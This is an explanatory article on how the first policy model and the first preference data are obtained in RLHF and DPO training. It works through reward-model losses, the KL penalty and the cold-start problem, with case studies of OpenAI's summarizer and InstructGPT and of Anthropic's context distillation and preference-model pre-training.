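# How the first model and the first preference data are obtained in preference-based training of language models

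## What must exist before training on preferences can begin

Preference-based training methods improve a language model using judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Developers run these methods in a cycle called the preference loop. The current model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and people or other models compare them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these comparisons. Developers then train the current model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and the improved model writes the next batch of answers.

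Each round of preference training after the first starts with the model, and usually some data, from the previous round. In the first round, the developer has just a base model, which has learned only to predict text and often does not answer questions.

### What a base model does with an instruction

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Training a base model means adjusting it to give higher probability to the tokens that come next in a very large collection of documents. This objective does not involve users or requests, so the model continues an instruction as it would the beginning of any document, with whatever text tends to follow.

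A base model sometimes continues a question with an answer, but often it does not. Fortune (2022) wrote that GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing similar phrases. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says a base model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as a quiz sheet would. The information needed to answer is usually in the model. When Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, but then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

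Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an objective mismatch because training rewards a model for capturing the statistics of language, while users have goals of their own. For many tasks, nobody can write the user's goal as a formula to train on directly. Their example is a request for something funny. Users of GPT-3 worked around the mismatch through their prompts. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), they could get the model to perform tasks with carefully engineered prompts, for instance by arranging the text so that a good answer was also the most likely continuation.

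### Imitation, scoring and reinforcement

The simplest way to change the model itself is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer, and continue training the model on them. The loss is the same as in the original training, except that it usually counts only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. After SFT, the model answers when asked and then stops, but it has learned to do this by imitation. A demonstration gives one acceptable answer without showing which other answers would be worse, and good demonstrations are laborious to write. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, for both people and models.

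Comparisons exploit that difference, and the reward model turns them into a number. It is normally a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score r(x, y). Developers train it on pairs in which a judge has chosen one answer and rejected the other, with the pairwise loss

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which assumes that the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

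For the moon-landing request, one answer explains the landing in simple words, and the other lists five more requests of the same kind. A labeler chooses the first. If the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, and a pair that the model ranks wrongly changes it more than a pair it ranks correctly.

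The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would produce the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. A reward therefore shows only how an answer compares with the answers the judges saw, so a reward model trained entirely on bad answers learns to rank bad answers.

Reinforcement learning puts the scores to use. The model in training, now called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well and lowers the probability of those that score badly. Left unchecked, this process drifts toward odd text that happens to score highly, because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it was trained on. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The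 quantity to maximize becomes

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under a reference model, normally the model from which the run started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer scores 2.0, but the policy has become 148 times as likely to write it as the reference model. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, the penalty is 0.5, and 1.5 remains.

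Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective with fewer parts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solved for the reward, this gives r as β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a pair, both answers belong to the same prompt, so that term cancels. What is left goes into the pairwise loss:

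−log σ( β log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] )

A developer can minimize this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making chosen answers more likely, relative to the reference model, than rejected ones. DPO still needs the comparisons and a model to start from, which appears in the loss as the reference model.

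### The three missing inputs

The first round of preference training requires prompts that look like instructions, a policy whose answers are worth comparing, and an initial set of comparisons. Starting is difficult because each of these is easiest to get from someone who already has the other two.

Prompts should come from users, but users send instructions only to a model that follows them. OpenAI faced this problem with InstructGPT, its first general instruction-following model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that customers did not often submit instructions to the regular GPT-3, so hired labelers had to write the first ones. Customers supplied real instructions once they could try an early version of InstructGPT trained on demonstrations. The policy, which is the model being trained, needs prompts to practice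 on and comparisons between answers to get beyond imitating demonstrations. Those comparisons require both prompts and a policy, and the two answers in each pair must differ in quality.

Suppose each answer is either usable or unusable, and the model writes a usable one with probability p, independently each time. The probability that a pair contains exactly one usable answer is then 2p(1−p), since the usable answer can be either the first or the second.

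| Chance that an answer is usable (p) | Both unusable | Exactly one usable | Both usable | Informative pairs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96.0% | 3.9% | 0.04% | about 390 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 5,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% | 950 |

A developer who pays for 10,000 labels on a model that succeeds one time in fifty gets about 390 pairs that separate a usable answer from an unusable one. If SFT first raises the success rate to one in two, the same number of labels yields about 5,000 such pairs. Without SFT, getting 5,000 would take roughly 128,000 labels. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, so the difference matters financially. Asking labelers to rank more answers at once helps somewhat. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers four to nine answers per prompt, and at a success rate of one in fifty, a set of nine contains at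 least one usable answer about 17% of the time.

The scarcity returns at p = 0.95, but it is less troublesome there because the developer can lower p by raising the standard for a usable answer or finding harder prompts. At p = 0.02, the only comparable remedy is to improve the model.

The calculation allows only two grades of answer, but real answers have many. Of two unusable replies, one may drift into quiz questions while the other starts to explain and then becomes incoherent, and a labeler can sensibly prefer the second. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the other, and that models can learn from well-labeled pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. The 390 is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a forecast. However, fine distinctions are harder to label consistently. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with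 one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% that coin flips would give. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built comparisons for the system in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it had a model judge each pair four times and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, apparently because it considered near-ties of little use.

The formula also treats p as the same for every prompt. If a model always succeeds on half the prompts and always fails on the rest, its average success rate is 0.5, but none of its pairs are informative. A starting model has to sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on the same prompt, and an average success rate does not show whether it does.

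### Why the starting model matters after the start

The starting model affects the result in several ways, even though the loop later improves it. First, it writes the first answers to be compared. The reward model learns from those answers and is most accurate on answers like them. Lambert calls comparisons "on-policy" when they come from the current family of models, and considers them more robust than comparisons taken from elsewhere, because different models write differently. In InstructGPT, the reward model was also built from an SFT model.

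The starting model is also the first version of the policy. Reinforcement learning can make a kind of answer more common only if the policy sometimes produces it, because answers that are never sampled get no score, however highly the reward model would have rated them.

Finally, the starting model is usually the reference in the KL penalty, which limits how far training can move the policy. The result underlying DPO shows how strong this limit is. Suppose a usable answer scores 3 points more than an unusable one and β is 1. The best possible policy then multiplies the starting model's odds of a usable answer by e³, or about 20. A starting model that succeeds 50% of the time would improve to 95%, but one that succeeds 2% of the time would reach only 29%, even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization. A smaller β would allow more movement, but it would take the policy into regions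 where the reward model has little training data.

Developers still use one SFT checkpoint as both the initial policy and the reference model, as in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains a model to do research with search tools. They can loosen the reference model's constraint on the policy by updating the reference during training. DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, although each new reference was still derived from the first.

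When the SFT model behind a set of comparisons is unavailable, as happens with public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a substitute to imitate the chosen answers and using it as the reference model for DPO. This reduces but does not eliminate the gap between the model that generated the pairs and the one trained on them.

### Two meanings of "cold start"

The difficulty of the first turn of the preference loop is commonly called the cold start, though the term has also had a second meaning since 2025. In the older sense, a cold start is a situation in which a system has to act before it has any of the data it would normally learn from. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses the term this way for the problem of estimating a user's preferences before observing a single choice. In the preference loop, a cold start means having neither a usable policy nor any comparisons.

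In the newer sense, a cold start is a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning. The usage spread from DeepSeek-R1, whose developers fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand examples of written-out reasoning and called these "cold-start data". *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) uses "cold start" for the unstable early phase of reinforcement learning and describes the examples as a remedy for it. The name for the problem then seems to have been applied to the remedy, which would link the two senses.

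Papers use "cold start" inconsistently, so a reader cannot infer from the term alone whether any imitation took place. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) applies "cold-start approach" to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, and *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) likewise reserves "cold-start" for runs without an SFT warm-up. In *Metis-SPECS* (2025), the cold-start stage consists of DPO on pairs that the model generated itself.

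Developers also disagree about whether the stage is necessary. Half of the research-agent papers tabulated in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) skip it for simplicity, while the other half report steadier early training and faster convergence. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), where a model learns to summarize a user's preferences, rewards did not rise steadily without it. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) found the same final accuracy with and without it, but runs that started directly from the base model occasionally collapsed into garbled commands. The stage plausibly matters most when the untrained model almost never earns a reward, as in the p = 0.02 problem described earlier.

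A training recipe can also include a cold-start stage without being a cold start in the older sense. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes recent open recipes as loops of imitation and reinforcement, in which each stage collects material for the next. DeepSeek-R1's own cold-start examples began as outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

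## OpenAI's summarizer and InstructGPT: prompts and answers written by hired labelers

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI developed its method for starting preference-based training. It began with models that continued stories or summarized text, tasks for which prompts and often sample answers were already available online. InstructGPT had to handle whatever customers asked, so OpenAI paid people to write the first requests and answers.

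### A base model as the first policy

The early experiments used GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave the 774-million-parameter version four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a short book excerpt, either in a positive, happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from Reddit.

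A base model can attempt all four tasks without knowing how to follow instructions, because each can be posed as text to continue. The style tasks already consist of continuing text, and the researchers' only preparation was to fine-tune GPT-2 on books. For summaries, they put "TL;DR:" after the article or post. Internet users write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short version of their own long posts, so a summary is a likely continuation. The researchers checked 30 of these zero-shot summaries (written without any training on the task) from each source, and only 6 of each 30 stuck to statements that the original supported.

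That is a success rate of 0.2, ten times the rate that gave almost no informative pairs in the earlier calculation. Labelers also saw four samples at a time and picked the best. If samples are accurate independently of one another, a set of four contains at least one accurate summary about 59% of the time and almost never contains four. The base model could therefore produce the first answers for comparison. A copy of the base model became the reward model, and the base model also served as the reference for the KL penalty. For this start, people wrote only the labeling instructions, to which the researchers added about 100 example judgments.

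Comparisons between the starting model's own samples were enough for the simpler style tasks, but not for summarization. Labelers preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 choices to the starting model's 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices made little difference. Summarization took up to 60,000 labels, and Ziegler and colleagues had to keep collecting them as the model changed. When all 60,000 labels compared the starting model's samples, the resulting summarizer lost about 65% of its matchups with the one trained on fresh samples. For the style tasks, the two ways of collecting labels worked equally well.

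Both summarization datasets also contain summaries written by people. This allowed a direct comparison of two starting models, unmodified GPT-2 and GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning on those summaries. Each model then went through preference training with 60,000 labels.

| Result after preference training | Base-model start | Supervised start |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit: labelers preferred it | 80% | 20% |
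| Reddit: whole sentences copied from the post | 71% | 6% |
| Reddit: accurate summaries, as judged by the researchers | 26 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Reddit: average ROUGE score | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| News: labelers preferred it | 74% | 26% |
| News: whole sentences copied from the article | 98% | 30% |
| News: accurate summaries, as judged by the researchers | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| News: average ROUGE score | 28.7 | 31.6 |

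Labelers clearly favored the model that had skipped imitation, though the other model scored higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. Copying explains much of the labelers' preference. The model that started from plain GPT-2 learned to copy whole sentences and skip irrelevant openings, and copied sentences are usually still true. The model that had first imitated people paraphrased, often badly, swapping names or running separate facts together. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying.

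This is weak evidence that a base model is the better starting point. The same labelers preferred the copying model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time. They also preferred the post's first three sentences to the human-written summaries 97% of the time, and to the copying model's summaries 55% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were not judging quality as the researchers intended, possibly because checking for copied sentences is quick. When choosing the best of four samples, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the labelers only around 40%.

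The experiment does show that the starting model can determine which solution preference training reaches. Before reinforcement learning, the two models began a summary of a Reddit post with the post's first three words about equally often, in 1.3% and 1.5% of cases. Afterward, the model trained from the base model did so in 28.3% of cases, and the model trained from the supervised one in 7.9%.

### Reddit's free demonstrations

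*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the Reddit task but started from a supervised model. Its data came from *TL;DR* (Völske, Potthast and colleagues, 2017), which collected about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR" summary. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, unsuitable topics and summaries shorter than 24 or longer than 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts with summaries.

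Summarization was easy to start because each of these posts could serve as a prompt and its writer's summary as a demonstration, so the researchers had to pay only for the comparisons. Reinforcement learning needs only the posts, so for that step they could use a larger set of 287,790, including many whose summaries they had rejected.

The first reward model learned from 10,790 of these comparisons. In 5,404, labelers chose between the Reddit writer's summary and one from a supervised model, and in the other 5,386 they chose between two summaries from that model. The free Reddit summaries therefore served both as text to imitate and as answers to judge. Including one in a pair guarantees a human answer even if the first model is weak, and makes the pair easier to label. The best labelers agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time when comparing a human summary with a supervised model's.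 The weakest labelers agreed with them about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning.

The researchers then sent labelers summaries from newer models and retrained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Most of the roughly 65,000 comparisons in the final set still came from the early sources. Based on the published counts, about 63% involve only summaries written by humans or supervised models, while about 23% include a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

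Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model's summaries to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. For the 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model, the figure was about 65% even after correcting for its longer summaries. A policy that starts by imitating people can therefore end up writing better summaries than they did, at least when they were writing casually on Reddit.

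It is hard to say how much of this came from the supervised start, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models, collected labels in large batches and avoided training on news, where copying the opening sentences already works well. They also supervised their labelers closely, until labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

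The 61% and 43% come from comparing preference training with imitation of text that was free to collect but uneven in quality. Imitating carefully written summaries might have narrowed the gap. The researchers did not test this because the training comparisons had taken thousands of hours of labelers' time, and they judged it too expensive to spend the same time on high-quality demonstrations.

### Writing the first instructions

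A general assistant has no equivalent of "TL;DR". OpenAI's paying customers sent prompts to GPT-3 through its API, an interface for sending text to a model, but they had learned to write them for a text predictor. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, modeled on real usage, a customer who wants baby names types a heading, two names and the number 3 for the model to continue. Someone using InstructGPT would ask for a list. Training on prompts like the first would teach a model little about answering direct requests.

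OpenAI therefore asked its labelers for three kinds of prompts. "Plain" prompts were any tasks they could think of, as long as the tasks varied. "Few-shot" prompts combined an instruction with several solved examples. "User-based" prompts were based on uses that people had described in their applications to the API waiting list.

OpenAI could turn each few-shot prompt into several training examples. Suppose a labeler writes the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and supplies four tweets, each marked positive or negative. The first training example contains the instruction, the last three tweets with their labels, and then the first tweet without its label. The model has to produce the missing label. The next example hides the second tweet's label and shows the other three. In general, K query-response pairs under one instruction become K training examples, each with the other K−1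 pairs as context.

The text lengths fit this method, since one would expect long prompts and very short answers if many examples consist of solved cases followed by a label. In the demonstration set, the median labeler-written prompt has 324 tokens and its answer 18, while the median customer prompt has 67 tokens and its answer 39.

The user-based prompts drew on private applications, so one labeler read a list of the applications and wrote vague, high-level task descriptions without details specific to any applicant. Other labelers then wrote prompts to fit the descriptions. OpenAI thus learned something about what customers wanted before it had a model that could follow their instructions.

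### From demonstrations to rankings

The labelers also wrote answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned the base GPT-3 model on the resulting demonstrations to make the first InstructGPT model. OpenAI used no comparisons in this step, and Ouyang and colleagues don't mention using a model that had already been through preference training.

According to OpenAI, this model was released in January 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the company's models. Whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI showed them a notice that it might train on their prompts. The company used prompts only from the Playground, not from customers' finished products, because consent was easier to get there. It also removed personal information from the training prompts, dropped near-duplicates that shared a long beginning, and took at most about 200 prompts per customer.

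Labelers could now compare answers to real requests. They ranked four to nine answers for each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The 33,207 training prompts therefore gave between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers discarded.

These pairs hold less information than the same number of separate judgments would. An answer ranked last of nine, for example, loses eight pairs, all for the same reason. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate judgments, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the particular training answers too closely. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

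As with the summarizer, most of the ranked answers used to train the reward model came from supervised models trained on demonstrations. Some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model's starting weights mattered less. The final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, a choice made mostly for historical reasons, and the researchers got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model.

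This first stage mainly required people's time. Fine-tuning the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, on demonstrations took about 0.13% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and reinforcement learning took under 2%.

Some of the InstructGPT models that customers used were trained differently. OpenAI noted in 2022 that the versions on its API were trained on the same human data with a slightly different method. A LessWrong forum post, *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, later pointed out that two of them, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were not trained with the reinforcement learning described in the paper. OpenAI had instead trained them to imitate human demonstrations and model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

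### When handwritten prompts stop being needed

The sources of the training prompts show how quickly customers took over from labelers.

| Training stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Labelers' share | What labelers added to each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 89% | An answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 20% | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
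| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 0% | Nothing |

Once customers had a model that followed instructions, they supplied more prompts than the labelers had written, and these showed what people used the model for. Labelers no longer needed to write prompts, but people still had to rank the answers to the new ones. After the reward model could score answers, reinforcement learning ran on customers' prompts with no new human labels.

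Labelers invented a smaller share of the tasks than the 89% suggests, since one few-shot instruction could produce several of the 11,295 examples. They wrote more than 89% of the answers, because they also wrote the demonstrations for the 1,430 customer prompts. The counts show how much data OpenAI used, which may be more than it needed. For example, the reward model might have done as well without the handwritten prompts, which made up a fifth of its data.

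InstructGPT's demonstration set was small for a task as broad as following instructions. The summarizer had learned a single skill from almost ten times as many examples, all of them free. OpenAI also had a waiting list of customers ready to try an imperfect model, which many developers lack. A developer without users would have to keep writing prompts or find them elsewhere.

### Few-shot prompts and public datasets as alternatives

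Ouyang and colleagues also tested a cheaper alternative to hiring people to write demonstrations. They left GPT-3 unchanged and put a few-shot prefix in front of each request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour writing prefixes and entered their best two in a small competition.

OpenAI also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections that turn existing language-processing datasets into instructions with answers. They trained each copy on about a million examples and kept the version saved after 896,000, roughly 70 times the number of demonstrations in InstructGPT's own set.

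| 175-billion-parameter model | How often labelers preferred it to the SFT model | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | not given | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix | not given | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 29.8% | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 26.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on labelers' demonstrations (SFT) | – | 73.4% |

Despite their size, the two public collections improved GPT-3's performance on customers' requests only to about the level it reached with the few-shot prefix. Ouyang and colleagues point to a mismatch in tasks. Public datasets favor tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The public datasets may also have had less varied inputs.

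The table shows less clearly how much demonstrations improve on a good prefix. InstructGPT beat the SFT model and the model with a prefix by similar margins, given an uncertainty of about four percentage points on the 71%. But when the researchers compared each model directly with the SFT model, the model with a prefix did worse. Relying on a prefix also makes it harder to collect prompts, because a customer's plain request won't work without one.

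The test gave the SFT model an advantage because the test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, and so were closer to the SFT model's training prompts than to anything in FLAN or T0. A test on exam-style questions could have turned out differently.

Comparisons also helped to select the alternatives, though none of these models learned from them directly. Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model to choose the prefix, the versions of the FLAN and T0 models to keep, and the final SFT model. The SFT model's error on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving, so they trained for 16 passes. A developer at a true cold start, with no reward model to consult, might have stopped training too early.

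These win rates measure how good the answers were before any reinforcement learning, so they also leave open which model would be the best starting point for preference training. A first policy must also produce answers that differ in useful ways. A model trained on public instructions might improve quickly once it had comparisons, and Meta later began Llama 2-Chat with public instruction data.

### Whose preferences the labelers supplied

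About 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. OpenAI chose them with a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the replies, looking for at least roughly 75% agreement and an average grade of 6 out of 7. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

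This selected labelers who already tended to agree with the researchers. The researchers then wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Among the 19 labelers who filled in a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Customers had some influence through their prompts, but they were not a broad group, because the API's waiting list had begun with OpenAI employees and was tilted toward people they knew.

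OpenAI told the labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while producing training data, but reversed this order for the final evaluations. The first demonstrations and comparisons therefore taught the model to comply with requests that the evaluators might have wanted it to handle differently.

Even with this shared training, the labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Most comparisons had a single labeler, so researchers usually could not tell from the data where others would have chosen differently. If 40 people disagree this often, a model could easily pick up the habits of a few of them.

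Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by hiring more labelers from the same companies, who took no screening test and produced no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did, and agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers in the fifth group with 69.6% accuracy.

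Both results make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it. They are much weaker evidence about people outside this labor market, because the new labelers came from the same two companies, and the five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions. OpenAI acknowledged that more work was needed on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

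## Anthropic's first assistant: fourteen written conversations and public votes

OpenAI's labelers wrote answers to 12,725 prompts for InstructGPT's initial supervised training. In 2021 Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees had just founded, made its first assistant using fourteen written conversations. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed these conversations before each user's request as a prefix and had a base model continue the text. OpenAI had tested shorter prefixes on GPT-3, but Anthropic also trained the model to respond as if the prefix were there. To reduce the number of comparisons it needed from paid workers, Anthropic first trained its reward model on millions of votes and edits from public websites.

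### Fourteen conversations in place of demonstrations

Two of the researchers, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, made up the conversations, which total about 4,600 words. In each one, a person asks an AI assistant for help, and the assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Olsson and Kaplan did not design the conversations carefully, and wrote them before the team had built any tests to score well on.

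The method relies on in-context learning, a base model's tendency to pick up and continue a pattern in its prompt. After fourteen conversations with the same assistant, the most likely continuation of a new question is another reply from that assistant. The format also lets the software detect where a reply ends, because every turn opens with a speaker label. After finishing a reply, the model writes the label for the human's next turn, and the software cuts the text there.

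None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The prompted models still avoided harmful behavior in many cases, apparently because refusing fits the character that the conversations portray. The toxicity of the models' text, as measured by an automated detector, rose with model size in unprompted models but tended to fall with size in prompted ones.

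The approach needs a large model. Askell and colleagues tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Placing the conversations before a coding task improved the code written by the 13-billion and 52-billion models but worsened the code written by the smaller ones.

A large model may need far fewer than fourteen conversations. Paid workers chatted with two models at a time and picked the better reply at each turn. A 52-billion-parameter model prompted with one example conversation won 47% of the time against the same model prompted with all fourteen. The researchers left out models with no prompt because they expected these models to break the dialogue format and keep writing past the end of a reply. Much of the benefit may therefore come from establishing that the text is a conversation with an assistant.

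### Conditioning on a text and training on it

Anthropic's models could read 8,192 tokens at a time, and the prompt containing the fourteen conversations left only about 1,500 of these for the user's request and the reply. Fine-tuning the model on the conversations and then removing them from the prompt would free up space, but it teaches the model something different than keeping them in the prompt does.

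Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with counting. If a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, a language model gives very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the same list and then given an empty prompt has no reason to begin with 64, because it has learned that texts tend to be lists that count up from 1. In the experiment, the fine-tuned models became very confident at counting once a sequence had started, but they never learned to start with 64 and 65.

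Fine-tuning on a text C changes P(X), the probability the model gives to any text X, so that texts like C become more likely. Prompting with C leaves the model unchanged and uses P(X | C), the probability of X given that C came before. A model fine-tuned on the fourteen conversations would become more likely to produce similar documents, including their topics and the users' questions, but an assistant has to reply to a new question that follows them. Fourteen documents are also so few that a model can easily memorize them and lose some of its general ability.

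### Context distillation

Askell and colleagues' solution, context distillation, trains a model without the prompt to make the same predictions as a model with it. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original base model, which stays fixed and is given the conversations C as input. The model in training, p_θ, is not given them. The text X comes from a large general collection. At each position in X, the loss compares the two models' probabilities for the next token.

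For example, suppose X has reached the end of a question. With the conversations placed before X, the base model gives a probability of 0.8 to a token that begins an answer and 0.2 to one that begins another question. The model in training gives 0.3 and 0.7. The loss at this position is 0.8 log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. Once training has moved its probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is about 0.03, and it reaches zero when the two models' probabilities match.

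In practice the procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers put the fourteen conversations, and a label opening a new human turn, in front of many pieces of text. Half of the text came from the base model's own training data. The other half came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, with each answer labeled as the assistant's.
2. They ran the 52-billion base model over all of this once. For every token after the prompt, they stored the 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities, and lumped all other tokens into a 51st category.
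3. They removed the conversations and fine-tuned models of every size to reproduce the stored probabilities.

At each position in a Stack Exchange answer, the model in training learns to match the prompted model's whole set of probabilities for the next word, regardless of which word the Stack Exchange user chose. The answers are therefore not demonstrations in the usual sense. Nobody had to write answers for this step, and the model that supplied the probabilities had never been through preference training. This step also took little computation. In a later run, Anthropic distilled on 350 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 400 billion used to train the base model.

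The distilled models performed about as well as the prompted ones on many of the team's tests, including toxicity. Workers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence of a small loss. But the same workers preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to one a quarter of its size only 55% of the time, so they may have missed some of what distillation lost.

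In the team's evaluation of about 200 handwritten comparisons, distillation also did better than fine-tuning directly on the conversations. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers gave both models a short prompt. Direct fine-tuning would probably have been good enough for a developer willing to keep a couple of example conversations in the prompt.

### Votes and vandalism as practice comparisons

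Anthropic took free comparisons from Reddit, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, whereas OpenAI had used Reddit for free demonstrations for its summarizer. People on these sites judge one another's writing, and a reward model can be trained on those judgments before it is trained on comparisons collected for the purpose. Askell and colleagues call this stage preference model pre-training, since Anthropic calls a reward model a "preference model".

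| Source | What makes one text better | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | More votes, or acceptance by the person who asked | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | More votes for the last comment in a thread | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | The section as it stood after an editor reverted suspected vandalism | 1.4 million |

The Stack Exchange score is the base-2 logarithm of one plus the number of upvotes, rounded, with an extra point if the asker accepted the answer. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4 and an unaccepted one with 3 upvotes scores 2, so they form a pair in which the first is better. The logarithm keeps very popular answers from dominating, and rounding removes pairs whose votes are nearly equal. For Reddit, the researchers chose several dozen forums that they considered high quality.

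These pairs are far from on-distribution. People wrote both texts in each pair, mostly for other people, and a Wikipedia section is not an answer. The researchers therefore used the pairs only to prepare the reward model, which they then fine-tuned on a small set of comparisons from the task of interest. They tried seven tasks, including OpenAI's summary comparisons, a test of common sense and five sets of questions about ethics.

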